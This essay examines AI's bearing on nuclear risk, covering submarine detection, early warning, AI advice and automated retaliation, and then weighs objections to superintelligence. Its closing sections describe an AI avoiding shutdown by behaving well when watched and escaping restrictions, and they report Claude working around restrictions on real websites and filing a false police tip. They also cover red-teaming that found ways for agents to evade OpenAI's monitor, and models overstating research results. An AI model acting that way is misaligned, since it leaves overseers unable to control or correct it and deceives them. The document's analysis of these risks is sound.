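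Making submarines easier to detect might also calm a crisis. A missile submarine close to an enemy's coast could be used for a surprise attack. If a government could see that the enemy's submarines were in their usual areas, it would have less reason to fear such an attack, and the enemy would find it harder to prepare one in secret. Baker notes that countries already try to detect one another's submarines partly to foresee a first strike. Brooks argued that using American submarines to watch the Russian fleet in peacetime made war less likely, because the United States learned what normal operations looked like.

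Information about where a submarine is can also help to destroy it. The most reassuring sensors would reveal enough to warn of an attack but too little to aim a weapon. For example, a country's listening network off its own coast can warn that a missile submarine is approaching without threatening the same submarine in a distant bastion. A drone that trails the submarine from its home port provides more information and is much more threatening.

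Baker asks whether relations might stabilise by themselves if rival powers all lost their hidden forces at about the same time, but doesn't answer. The payoff example suggests that relations would become less stable, because each side would expect less retaliation if it struck first. Losing the hidden forces could be stabilising only if both sides had other weapons that were sure to survive an attack.

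### What happened in the Cold War

For decades from the late 1960s, American submarines regularly tried to trail Soviet missile submarines, as people now fear drones will do. The Soviet missiles had such a short range that the boats carrying them had to cross the Atlantic or Pacific to threaten most of the United States. A network of seabed hydrophones, the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), showed the American crews roughly where to look. Long and Green report that American submarines collided with the boats they were following at least three times in 1970.

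Admiral Jeremiah later said that the Navy of the mid-1980s could have done "something quite serious" to the Soviet force at very short notice, in almost any circumstances. That was probably not true everywhere or at all times. Even USS Batfish, which trailed a Soviet submarine for 44 days in 1978, first lost it in a storm and needed a patrol aircraft and about two days to find it again. According to the Submarine Force Museum, the Soviet crew made their submarine easier to follow by frequently using active sonar and coming near the surface twice a day. Batfish's commander was sure the crew would have behaved differently in a war. In 1986 another American submarine, USS Augusta, reportedly collided with a Soviet missile submarine that it had not detected.

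Long and Green do not claim that an American disarming strike would have worked. Much of the evidence is still secret, and Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, expects critics to object to how often the pair rely on words such as "likely" and "could have".

Moscow knew much about the threat, partly because John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, was selling it secrets. The Soviet navy responded by making its submarines harder to reach. The first Delta-class submarine went to sea in 1972 with missiles that had a range of about 7,800 km, so it could threaten the United States from Arctic waters near home. Dismukes thinks the Soviet navy was defending its bastions by 1973. The US Navy did not recognise this until 1980 or 1981, and for years it prepared for an attack on Atlantic shipping that Moscow had no serious plans to make.

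The United States then threatened the bastions openly. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war". An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) argued that the Soviet Union must not be able to keep these submarines as a secure reserve. In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's top officer, set out the Maritime Strategy, which called for destroying the submarines during the non-nuclear part of a war.

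Watkins expected the loss of submarines to make nuclear escalation less attractive to Soviet leaders, because they would have fewer weapons and a worse chance of coming out ahead. Critics expected it to make those leaders more desperate. The payoff example can support either view. A country that loses submarines is less able to limit the damage from its own first strike, which favours waiting, but it also fears that it is more likely to be disarmed.

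Soviet leaders were afraid of an American first strike. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYaN, a large effort to look for signs of one, according to IDA, a research institute that works for the US government. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews in which nearly all the officials said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. But American missiles and rearmament also gave them reasons to believe this, and it is hard to say how much the submarine hunt added to their fear.

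The Soviet Union also had a large force of land-based missiles, which it preferred partly because they were cheaper and partly because Soviet geography made submarines hard to deploy. Brooks called Soviet missile submarines "very much an afterthought". The Soviet Union could therefore tolerate a threat to its submarines more easily than Britain could today.

The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War is strong evidence that trailing missile submarines doesn't quickly lead to disaster, but much weaker evidence that the practice was safe. If trailing had added a 10% chance of nuclear war every year for 20 years, the chance of avoiding one would have been only 12%. At 1% a year, it would have been 82%. The Cold War record therefore can't rule out a yearly risk that would be unacceptable if it continued for long.

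It also provides almost no evidence about missile submarines in a conventional war, because the American and Soviet navies never fought one. Perse found that the Maritime Strategy probably told Moscow little that it had not already inferred from earlier American statements. Soviet leaders had years of peace in which to build longer-range missiles and organise their bastions, and they never had to decide what to do after an American torpedo sank one of their missile submarines.

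## Which other military uses of AI bear on nuclear war?

Geist claimed that AI can make nuclear war more likely without being smarter than people, and gave submarine hunting as his one example. Militaries could also use AI to warn of a missile attack, advise commanders, track mobile missiles on land, or retaliate automatically.

Seven of the nine nuclear powers, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. These promises cover only the decision itself, so governments can still use AI in much of what leads up to it.

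### Early warning

Satellites look for the heat of missile launches, and radars track the missiles as they approach. American warning systems already do some of this automatically. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could improve the way these systems process, check and present information. A system that found real launches sooner and raised fewer false alarms would give leaders more time to think.

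But nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks to train such a system on. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to use simulated attacks, which may differ from real ones in ways they did not foresee. An enemy or a third party might also hack the system or feed it false signals.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly thought the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. That system did not use machine learning, but Horowitz worries that AI could remove this kind of human check. A government that trusted the software might employ fewer watch officers, or the officer on duty might trust it too much to overrule it, which psychologists call automation bias.

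The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, as well as on the quality of the sensors. Suppose a system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and detects 99% of real attacks. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. If the chance of an attack during a crisis is 1 in 100 a day, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being real. Leaders who wrongly think an attack is that likely will probably believe a false alarm.

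There is little public evidence of how far this has gone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems without safeguards under way. Horowitz calls the evidence on how militaries will do it "nascent" at best. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This should cover early warning, but the human can still accept the system's output without questioning it.

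### Advice to commanders

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but officials gave it mainly data that confirmed their beliefs about American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

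Today's AI systems can summarise intelligence, pick out targets and propose plans, and militaries are using them in war. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false US intelligence report that an analyst prepared using AI in spring 2026, while the United States was fighting Iran. The report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces got ready to board the ship, and military planes were already in the air when someone found the mistake. One source thought the incident "almost started a war".

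The story rests on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Keating also says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that it is unclear how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered. Analysts made bad mistakes before they had AI, too. But Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where the information came from.

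Speed makes checking harder. On the first day of the war with Iran, the United States struck 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds, with the help of Maven, an AI command system made by Palantir. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause, and that Maven's part in the strike is still in question.

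This evidence shows that AI-assisted mistakes can reach commanders who are deciding whether to use force, including against a nuclear power, though none of it shows AI advising a leader on nuclear weapons.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tried to find out what language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would advise in a nuclear crisis.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor at King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pairing of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from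 surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one, and told only the model whose action had changed.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

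Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They put each of the 9,514 resulting prompts to every model five times, which produced 380,560 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

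In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers, and nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended using the weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

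The models also gave inconsistent answers, which a commander who asked only once would not notice. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on the last move of a game in which only the model's side has nuclear weapons. Launching always wins, and the enemy cannot retaliate. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language.

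GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | The task | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Play a game of up to 40 turns against another model | 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Make one move, with no risk of retaliation | 100% of English runs |

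The first two rows differ partly because one counts answers and the other counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use each time, and the choices were independent, 47% of games would include at least one use. Payne found 95%, so the length of the games can't explain the whole gap. The deadlines, the need to win and the other side's moves probably matter too.

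In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for language models, only the winner launched in all 46 matches that ended in a nuclear strike. Launches were secret and ended the match, so the loser never had a warning to respond to. These rules could explain the one-sided result almost by themselves, so it is weak evidence that deterrence failed.

We therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how likely a real nuclear war is. None of the three in the table included human experts doing the same task for comparison, and a military system would have its own instructions, data and tools. Newer models may also behave differently. The experiments do show that a model's advice can change with a deadline or the language it reasons in, or when it is asked the same question again. A model that has been cautious in one test may not be cautious in the next, so a military would have to test the exact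 system it planned to use, many times and under many conditions.

### Tracking mobile missiles

Some land-based missiles travel on large trucks, and like submarines they survive by being hard to find. Horowitz describes how drones could watch an area continuously while software combined their images with other intelligence, perhaps fast enough to follow the trucks in near real time. Tracking trucks avoids the main difficulty of submarine hunting, because cameras and radar work well on land.

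The attacker also has to hit the launcher before it moves. In the 30 minutes a missile might take to arrive, a launcher driving at 60 km/h could travel 30 km, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 km² if it can drive in any direction. The attacker would have to keep watching and redirect the missile in flight, or already have weapons close by.

False alarms are a problem here too. Imagine a country with 100 launchers and 100,000 trucks that look similar from above. Software that recognised 95% of the launchers and mistook only 1% of the trucks for launchers would produce a list of 1,095 targets, of which 1,000 were trucks. It would also miss five launchers, which could still fire back.

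As with submarine hunting, even a poor system might frighten the other side into preparing to fire early. An owner who overestimated the system could also order a strike that left some launchers intact.

Maven shows that the US military can already use AI to strike many targets in a day. But striking a fixed building is much easier than following a launcher whose crew is trying to hide. As with submarines, the lack of a public demonstration is little evidence of whether a military can use AI to track these launchers.

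### Automated retaliation

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In Schwartz and Horowitz's description, it worked like this once someone had switched it on:

1. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground shaking and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
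2. If they found one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
3. If it could not, it gave the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

A person therefore still made the final decision. A fully automated system would leave out the officer.

The case for automation is that it deters a first strike. An enemy might attack first if it thought it could kill a country's leaders before they ordered a response, but it gains nothing by killing them if it knows that retaliation will come anyway. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that fast and stealthy missiles were shortening the time to respond, and that the United States might need an automated system of its own, based on AI. The case is weaker for a country with submarines safely hidden at sea, though someone still has to be able to give the order to launch.

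Critics answer that such a system could start a war by mistake, and that this risk must be very small for automation to be worthwhile. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on the leadership is 1 in 1,000 a year, and automation would halve it. Automation would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average, so a system that started a nuclear war by mistake more often than that would do more harm than good. Showing with 95% confidence that a system met this standard would take about 6,000 years of operation without a failure. Engineers could run simulations instead, but they would again have to guess what a real attack looks like.

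Automated systems have failed in less dangerous settings. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, and the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear launch. Horowitz thinks leaders have a strong reason to avoid full automation, because they want to keep control of escalation.

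Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation could also help an aggressor. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read a vague statement from Vladimir Putin warning NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, and then an explicit threat to respond with nuclear weapons. In one version of the threat, Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

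In a survey of 800 members of the public, people who read the automated version thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the threat than people who read the other version did. They also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely. Of those who read the automated version, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11% of the other group.

A second survey, of about 1,060 people, dropped the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but there was no longer clear evidence that it made people more willing to back down.

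In the third survey, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions. They put the chance that Russia would carry out the threat at about 39% in both, but were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

These results are about reactions to a story in which British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which would be hard to establish in reality. Still, the results weaken the case for automation as a purely defensive measure, because if a guaranteed response can deter an attacker, it can also help an invader keep what it has taken.

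### Why a better system can be more dangerous

Horowitz argues that the danger from these systems depends partly on the gap between how well they work and how well people think they work, so it need not fall steadily as they improve or rise steadily as they become more powerful.

Horowitz calls the time when people overestimate a new technology a "hype period". During it, users stop looking for errors. Later the technology may improve faster than its reputation, which creates a "trust gap" where users ignore a system that is right. The aim is calibration, which means trusting the system as much as its reliability justifies.

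An invented example shows how an improvement can backfire. Suppose officers have to decide whether to pass each warning on to the country's leaders:

| Warning system | False alarms a year | Share the officers catch | False alarms reaching leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 99% | 1 every 10 years |
| New, trusted too much | 1 | 80% | 1 every 5 years |
| New, checked as carefully as before | 1 | 99% | 1 every 100 years |

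The new system produces a tenth as many false alarms as the old one, but if the officers check them less carefully, twice as many reach the leaders as before. The new system is safer only if the officers catch more than 90% of its false alarms.

Distrust of a reliable AI system can also be dangerous. If the system correctly identified an alarm as false, officers who distrusted it might pass the alarm on anyway.

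People should find it easiest to calibrate their trust in a system when they use it often and soon learn whether it was right. Nuclear warning gives officers little of this feedback. They can learn from false alarms, but they have never seen a real attack, so they can't know how well the system would recognise one. Language models may pose a similar problem. A commander who has used one for hundreds of routine reports may come to trust it, but that experience is weak evidence of how it will perform in a nuclear crisis.

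Horowitz also gives a reason for optimism. Militaries want weapons that work, and the difficulty of testing AI thoroughly has slowed its adoption in the United States. That caution may be weaker in wartime, or in a country that fears losing its ability to retaliate.

### Is submarine hunting the most worrying of these?

For Britain, reliable submarine detection would be worse than any of these other uses of AI, because it could remove the country's whole deterrent. But it would require better sensors, large fleets and probably many years. AI advice needs only software on computers that militaries already have, and in 2026 it seems to have brought the United States close to a confrontation with China.

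Tracking mobile missiles may matter more than hunting submarines to China, Pakistan and North Korea, which depend on submarines much less than Britain does, or not at all. Fully automated retaliation could be the most dangerous use of AI if it failed, but it is also the one leaders have the most reason to avoid.

The most worrying use today is probably AI in intelligence and advice, followed by early warning. Both can affect any nuclear power, and a single error at the wrong moment could be enough to start a war. But they could also make war less likely by catching mistakes that people would miss. Submarine hunting offers fewer such benefits, so its overall effect is easier to predict. Geist's broader claim about AI and nuclear danger has held up better than his example.

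## Has the case against superintelligence held up since 2015?

Geist accepted that human-level AI was possible, but used the history of AI research to raise five technical objections to a sudden leap beyond it. Nobody has seen such a leap. AI has improved quickly, but over months and years, not the days or minutes Bostrom thought possible. Geist's reasons for ruling out the leap have held up less well, because most of them come from programs that worked very differently from today's.

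### Knowledge and reasoning

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, announced that machines could already think, learn and create. He and Allen Newell were working on the General Problem Solver, a program that compared its current position with its goal and looked for a step to reduce the difference. They hoped that a few powerful methods of inference like this one would make machines more intelligent than people.

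The program could solve logic puzzles and prove theorems in geometry, but it was bad at practical problems, which people rarely specify completely. In the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford concluded that almost any inference method would work, because a system's power came from its knowledge. Geist, in a review that TRANSCEND Media Service reprinted in full, saw this as a major obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because a machine that only refined its own reasoning would know no more about the world than before.

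Programmers in Feigenbaum's day had to enter most of that knowledge by hand. A modern language model acquires it by learning to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then train it further by rewarding correct answers, which also improves its reasoning.

Geist knew about neural networks, the technology behind these models, but wrote that they had yet to show the kind of reasoning that older programs could do. That is no longer true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the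 next day.

Geist had used Simon and Newell as a warning against overconfidence. They predicted that by 1967 a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Computers have since done both, but chess took until the late 1990s and a theorem this important took until 2026.

The emphasis on knowledge still counts against Bostrom's suggestion that a sufficiently superior mind might learn a lot just by examining its own workings. Today's models instead depend on an enormous record of what people have written and measured.

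### Problems that grow too fast

Geist's next objection was that more knowledge would make a machine slower. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had proved that even with very simple languages for storing facts, the time needed to answer a question could grow exponentially in the worst case.

Suppose each extra fact doubles the time a program needs. A program that takes one second with 50 facts would need about 17 minutes with 60 and 12 days with 70. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more facts in the same time. If all useful thinking were like this, extra computing power would bring very little extra intelligence.

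But a worst case may be rare. The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, mainly concerns methods that solve every version of a problem. A delivery company needs only a good route through the towns it serves, not the best route through every imaginable set of towns, and a computer can often find a good one quickly.

Even a small advantage in intelligence may also bring a large advantage in results, as the essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. For example, a player with a 55% chance of winning each game has about an 84% chance of winning a 101-game match.

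People face the same intractable problems. Geist himself wrote that people get by on fallible rules of thumb because exact answers would take too long. The limits therefore don't show how much better than people a machine could become. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a superintelligence could not know everything but still expects it to be far more capable than people.

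A recent result in mathematics illustrates both points. Computers often multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Decades of work had reduced the number of operations needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices to about n^2.37. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number can be reduced to about n^2.25 but no further, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For matrices with a million rows, n^2.25 is about a fifth of n^2.37, although the real saving also depends on constant factors that these formulas omit. The AI went well beyond what people had achieved, and it also proved a limit that no future AI can pass.

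### Programs that change themselves

Geist's best example of a self-improving program was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to discover new ideas. It could change its own concepts, and even its rules for finding new rules.

In 1981 Lenat entered EURISKO in the national tournament of a wargame in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of warships. Lenat, who had never played, gave EURISKO the rules and let it test fleets in simulated battles. Experienced players laughed at the odd collection of ships it chose, then lost to it, because it had found a combination of loopholes that made its defence unbeatable. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a completely different strategy.

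But most of EURISKO's ideas were stupid, and it could identify the good ones only by testing them exhaustively. Lenat had to weed out futile lines of work and gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. The program also made harmful changes to its own controls, so he eventually restricted how it could modify itself. Geist stressed that EURISKO could not have won without human help.

A person also led the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at first. Levent Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Lean shows which mathematical ideas work without a person having to judge them, as the simulated battles did for EURISKO's ideas. Much other research has no such test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026)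 see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

But AI may not need to rewrite itself to become superintelligent. Developers can use today's models to write code and run experiments for a separate, better model. Eric Drexler made a similar argument in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He expected that AI services with superintelligent abilities would probably arrive before any agent that radically modified itself, and that such agents would be less useful by then. EURISKO's troubles are good evidence against reaching superintelligence through a program that rewrites itself unsupervised, but much weaker evidence against a company reaching it by using AI to build its next AI.

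### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

AI that helps with AI research can cause an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 100 and the first round of research adds 10.

| Size of each gain compared with the last | Ability after 10 rounds | Ability after 50 rounds |
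|---|---|---|
| 80% | 145 | 150 |
| 100% | 200 | 600 |
| 110% | 259 | About 11,700 |

With gains of 80%, the system never gets past 150. With gains of 110%, it eventually grows explosively, though not in the first few rounds. The first row corresponds to Geist's belief in diminishing returns. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that defenders of a rapid leap have relied on implausible assumptions about growth.

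The table also leaves out how long a round takes. If a round means training a new model for several months, even the last row does not show an explosion within days.

Internal evidence from Google DeepMind supported Geist in October 2026. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

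Writing code is only part of AI research, which may explain why so much automation had so little effect. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project takes 55% as long as before. Even instant coding would only halve the time. Researchers might spend the other half waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which results to believe.

The evidence had become less clear by the end of November. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's judgement is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but it is more recent.

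Two tests of AI as a researcher support different conclusions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they had the advantage of having been exposed to the human method.

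*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI could choose good experiments. In eight open-ended research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and Claude drew conclusions from the results. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

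The two results are compatible, because a researcher can be very good at deciding what to try next within a defined task and still rarely invent a new method. Epoch AI's test is closer to what an intelligence explosion would need, so it is the better evidence for Geist's argument. But given the rapid doubling in *TasteVal*, a failure by one month's models is weak evidence about the next year's.

Kapoor and colleagues offer a different reason to doubt a sudden transformation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes the world. A hospital, for example, may take years to change its procedures after a better diagnostic tool appears. This argument would still apply if all of Geist's claims about computing were wrong. It would apply less to AI research itself, because a few companies can adopt their own tools quickly.

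This has become the main point of disagreement between two groups of forecasters, who compared their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). One group, which thinks superintelligence is possible within a decade, expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. The other, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, expects gradual economic growth of the kind earlier technologies brought. Neither group's forecast depends on the overnight leap that Geist attacked.

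### Trial and error

Geist found Bostrom's account of invention especially hard to believe. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold and persuades someone to mix proteins ordered by mail. The mixture becomes a primitive machine that builds better machines, until tiny factories worldwide release nerve gas at the same moment. Geist objected that inventors learn from countless failures, and that even a machine smarter than any human would have to do the same.

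The first step of the scenario looks less fanciful now. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over decades of trial and error. Building a working machine out of proteins also takes much more than knowing their shapes.

Trial and error doesn't have to be slow, either. If an invention takes 1,000 week-long experiments, one laboratory running them one at a time would need 19 years. A hundred laboratories could finish in ten weeks if no experiment depended on another's result. Experiments usually do depend on one another to some extent, so the real time would be somewhere in between. A better researcher might also need fewer experiments.

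An AI can make many attempts at a problem in mathematics or software entirely on a computer, but in biology or engineering it often has to wait for cells to grow or for someone to build a part. Geist's objection is therefore weak against the claim that AI could make rapid progress in theory, but still strong against the claim that a machine could invent decisive new weapons overnight.

### Superhuman in one field

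No human mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires outperforming humans in almost every field. Chess programs have long played better than any human without being much good at anything else.

Buteau's *AGI may be a phase not the finish line* summarises a Google DeepMind report that sets a similarly high standard. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform large, coordinated groups of human experts working over long periods. The report predicts that the first AGI will be far better than people at some tasks and only level with them at others.

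Current systems are very uneven in ability. In the same month as the Riemann proof, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The models often relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

How much this should reassure people depends on which skills are dangerous. A system doesn't need to write good research reports to break into computers, and it might do great harm while being bad at many ordinary jobs. But taking control of the world against human opposition, as in Bostrom's scenario, would require a wide range of skills, including planning over long periods without an automatic check on each step. Current models are weakest at this kind of work.

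### Would a superintelligence keep its goals?

Bostrom's remedy of giving a superintelligence the right goals at the start works only if the machine keeps them. Geist concluded from EURISKO and similar programs that even a superintelligent machine would struggle to keep its goals fixed as it became more intelligent.

Geist reasoned that machines solve hard problems by inventing new concepts that let them ignore irrelevant details. A machine then has to translate its goals into the new concepts, and no general method can guarantee that the translation preserves their meaning. For example, a machine whose goal is to keep patients healthy might find it useful to think of health as a set of test results, and end up pursuing good results in patients who feel terrible. Geist expected goals to mutate quickly, probably towards survival and reproduction.

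The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that goals would change often. If each new concept had a 1% chance of altering a goal, the goal would have only a 37% chance of staying the same through 100 new concepts, but at 0.01% per concept it would have a 99% chance. Geist didn't estimate the rate, and he based his prediction that goals would drift towards survival on an analogy with evolution, not on the mathematics.

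If Geist was right, Bostrom's remedy would fail, but the danger would remain. A powerful machine whose goals had drifted towards its own survival could be at least as dangerous as one whose goal was to make paperclips. Geist also thought that goal mutation would affect machines below or near human intelligence, which he considered much more plausible than superintelligence. His objection is therefore a good reason to look for other ways to control AI, not to stop funding AI safety research.

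Geist has since returned to the comparison with living things in *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which uses models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators of risk from AI.

### How misalignment could lead to loss of control

People could lose control of a misaligned system in the following way:

1. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they train the system by rewarding behaviour that looks good or passes a test.
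2. The system learns to pursue something that earns rewards in training but differs from what the developers intended. EURISKO's loopholes are a harmless example of how a program can satisfy the rules without doing what their authors had in mind.
3. The system becomes able to plan. A shutdown or retraining would interfere with almost any goal, so it may try to avoid both, perhaps by behaving well whenever it expects people to be watching.
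4. People give it access to computers, money or weapons because it is useful.
5. It becomes better at getting around restrictions than people are at enforcing them, and by the time they notice the problem, they can't stop it.

Geist's denial of a sudden leap matters most at the last step. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems should fail in visible ways before any system is strong enough to escape control, and developers can learn from those failures. They would then have many chances to get the systems' goals right, whereas Bostrom expected only one. But this helps only if developers detect the failures, understand them and are willing to slow down to fix them. Detection could fail because a system that behaves well only under observation could pass every test until it was strong enough to escape control.

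### What developers have seen so far

Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

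In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

A false tip is far less serious than a machine taking over the world, but the incidents show capable systems trying to get around restrictions, one of the behaviors that would make a stronger system dangerous. They also show that a developer can take weeks to notice what its own model has done on the open internet.

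Monitoring has gaps at other companies too. Two researchers, one from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have evaded the system, but does not show that any agent did. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the training runs in which a model learns from rewards. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

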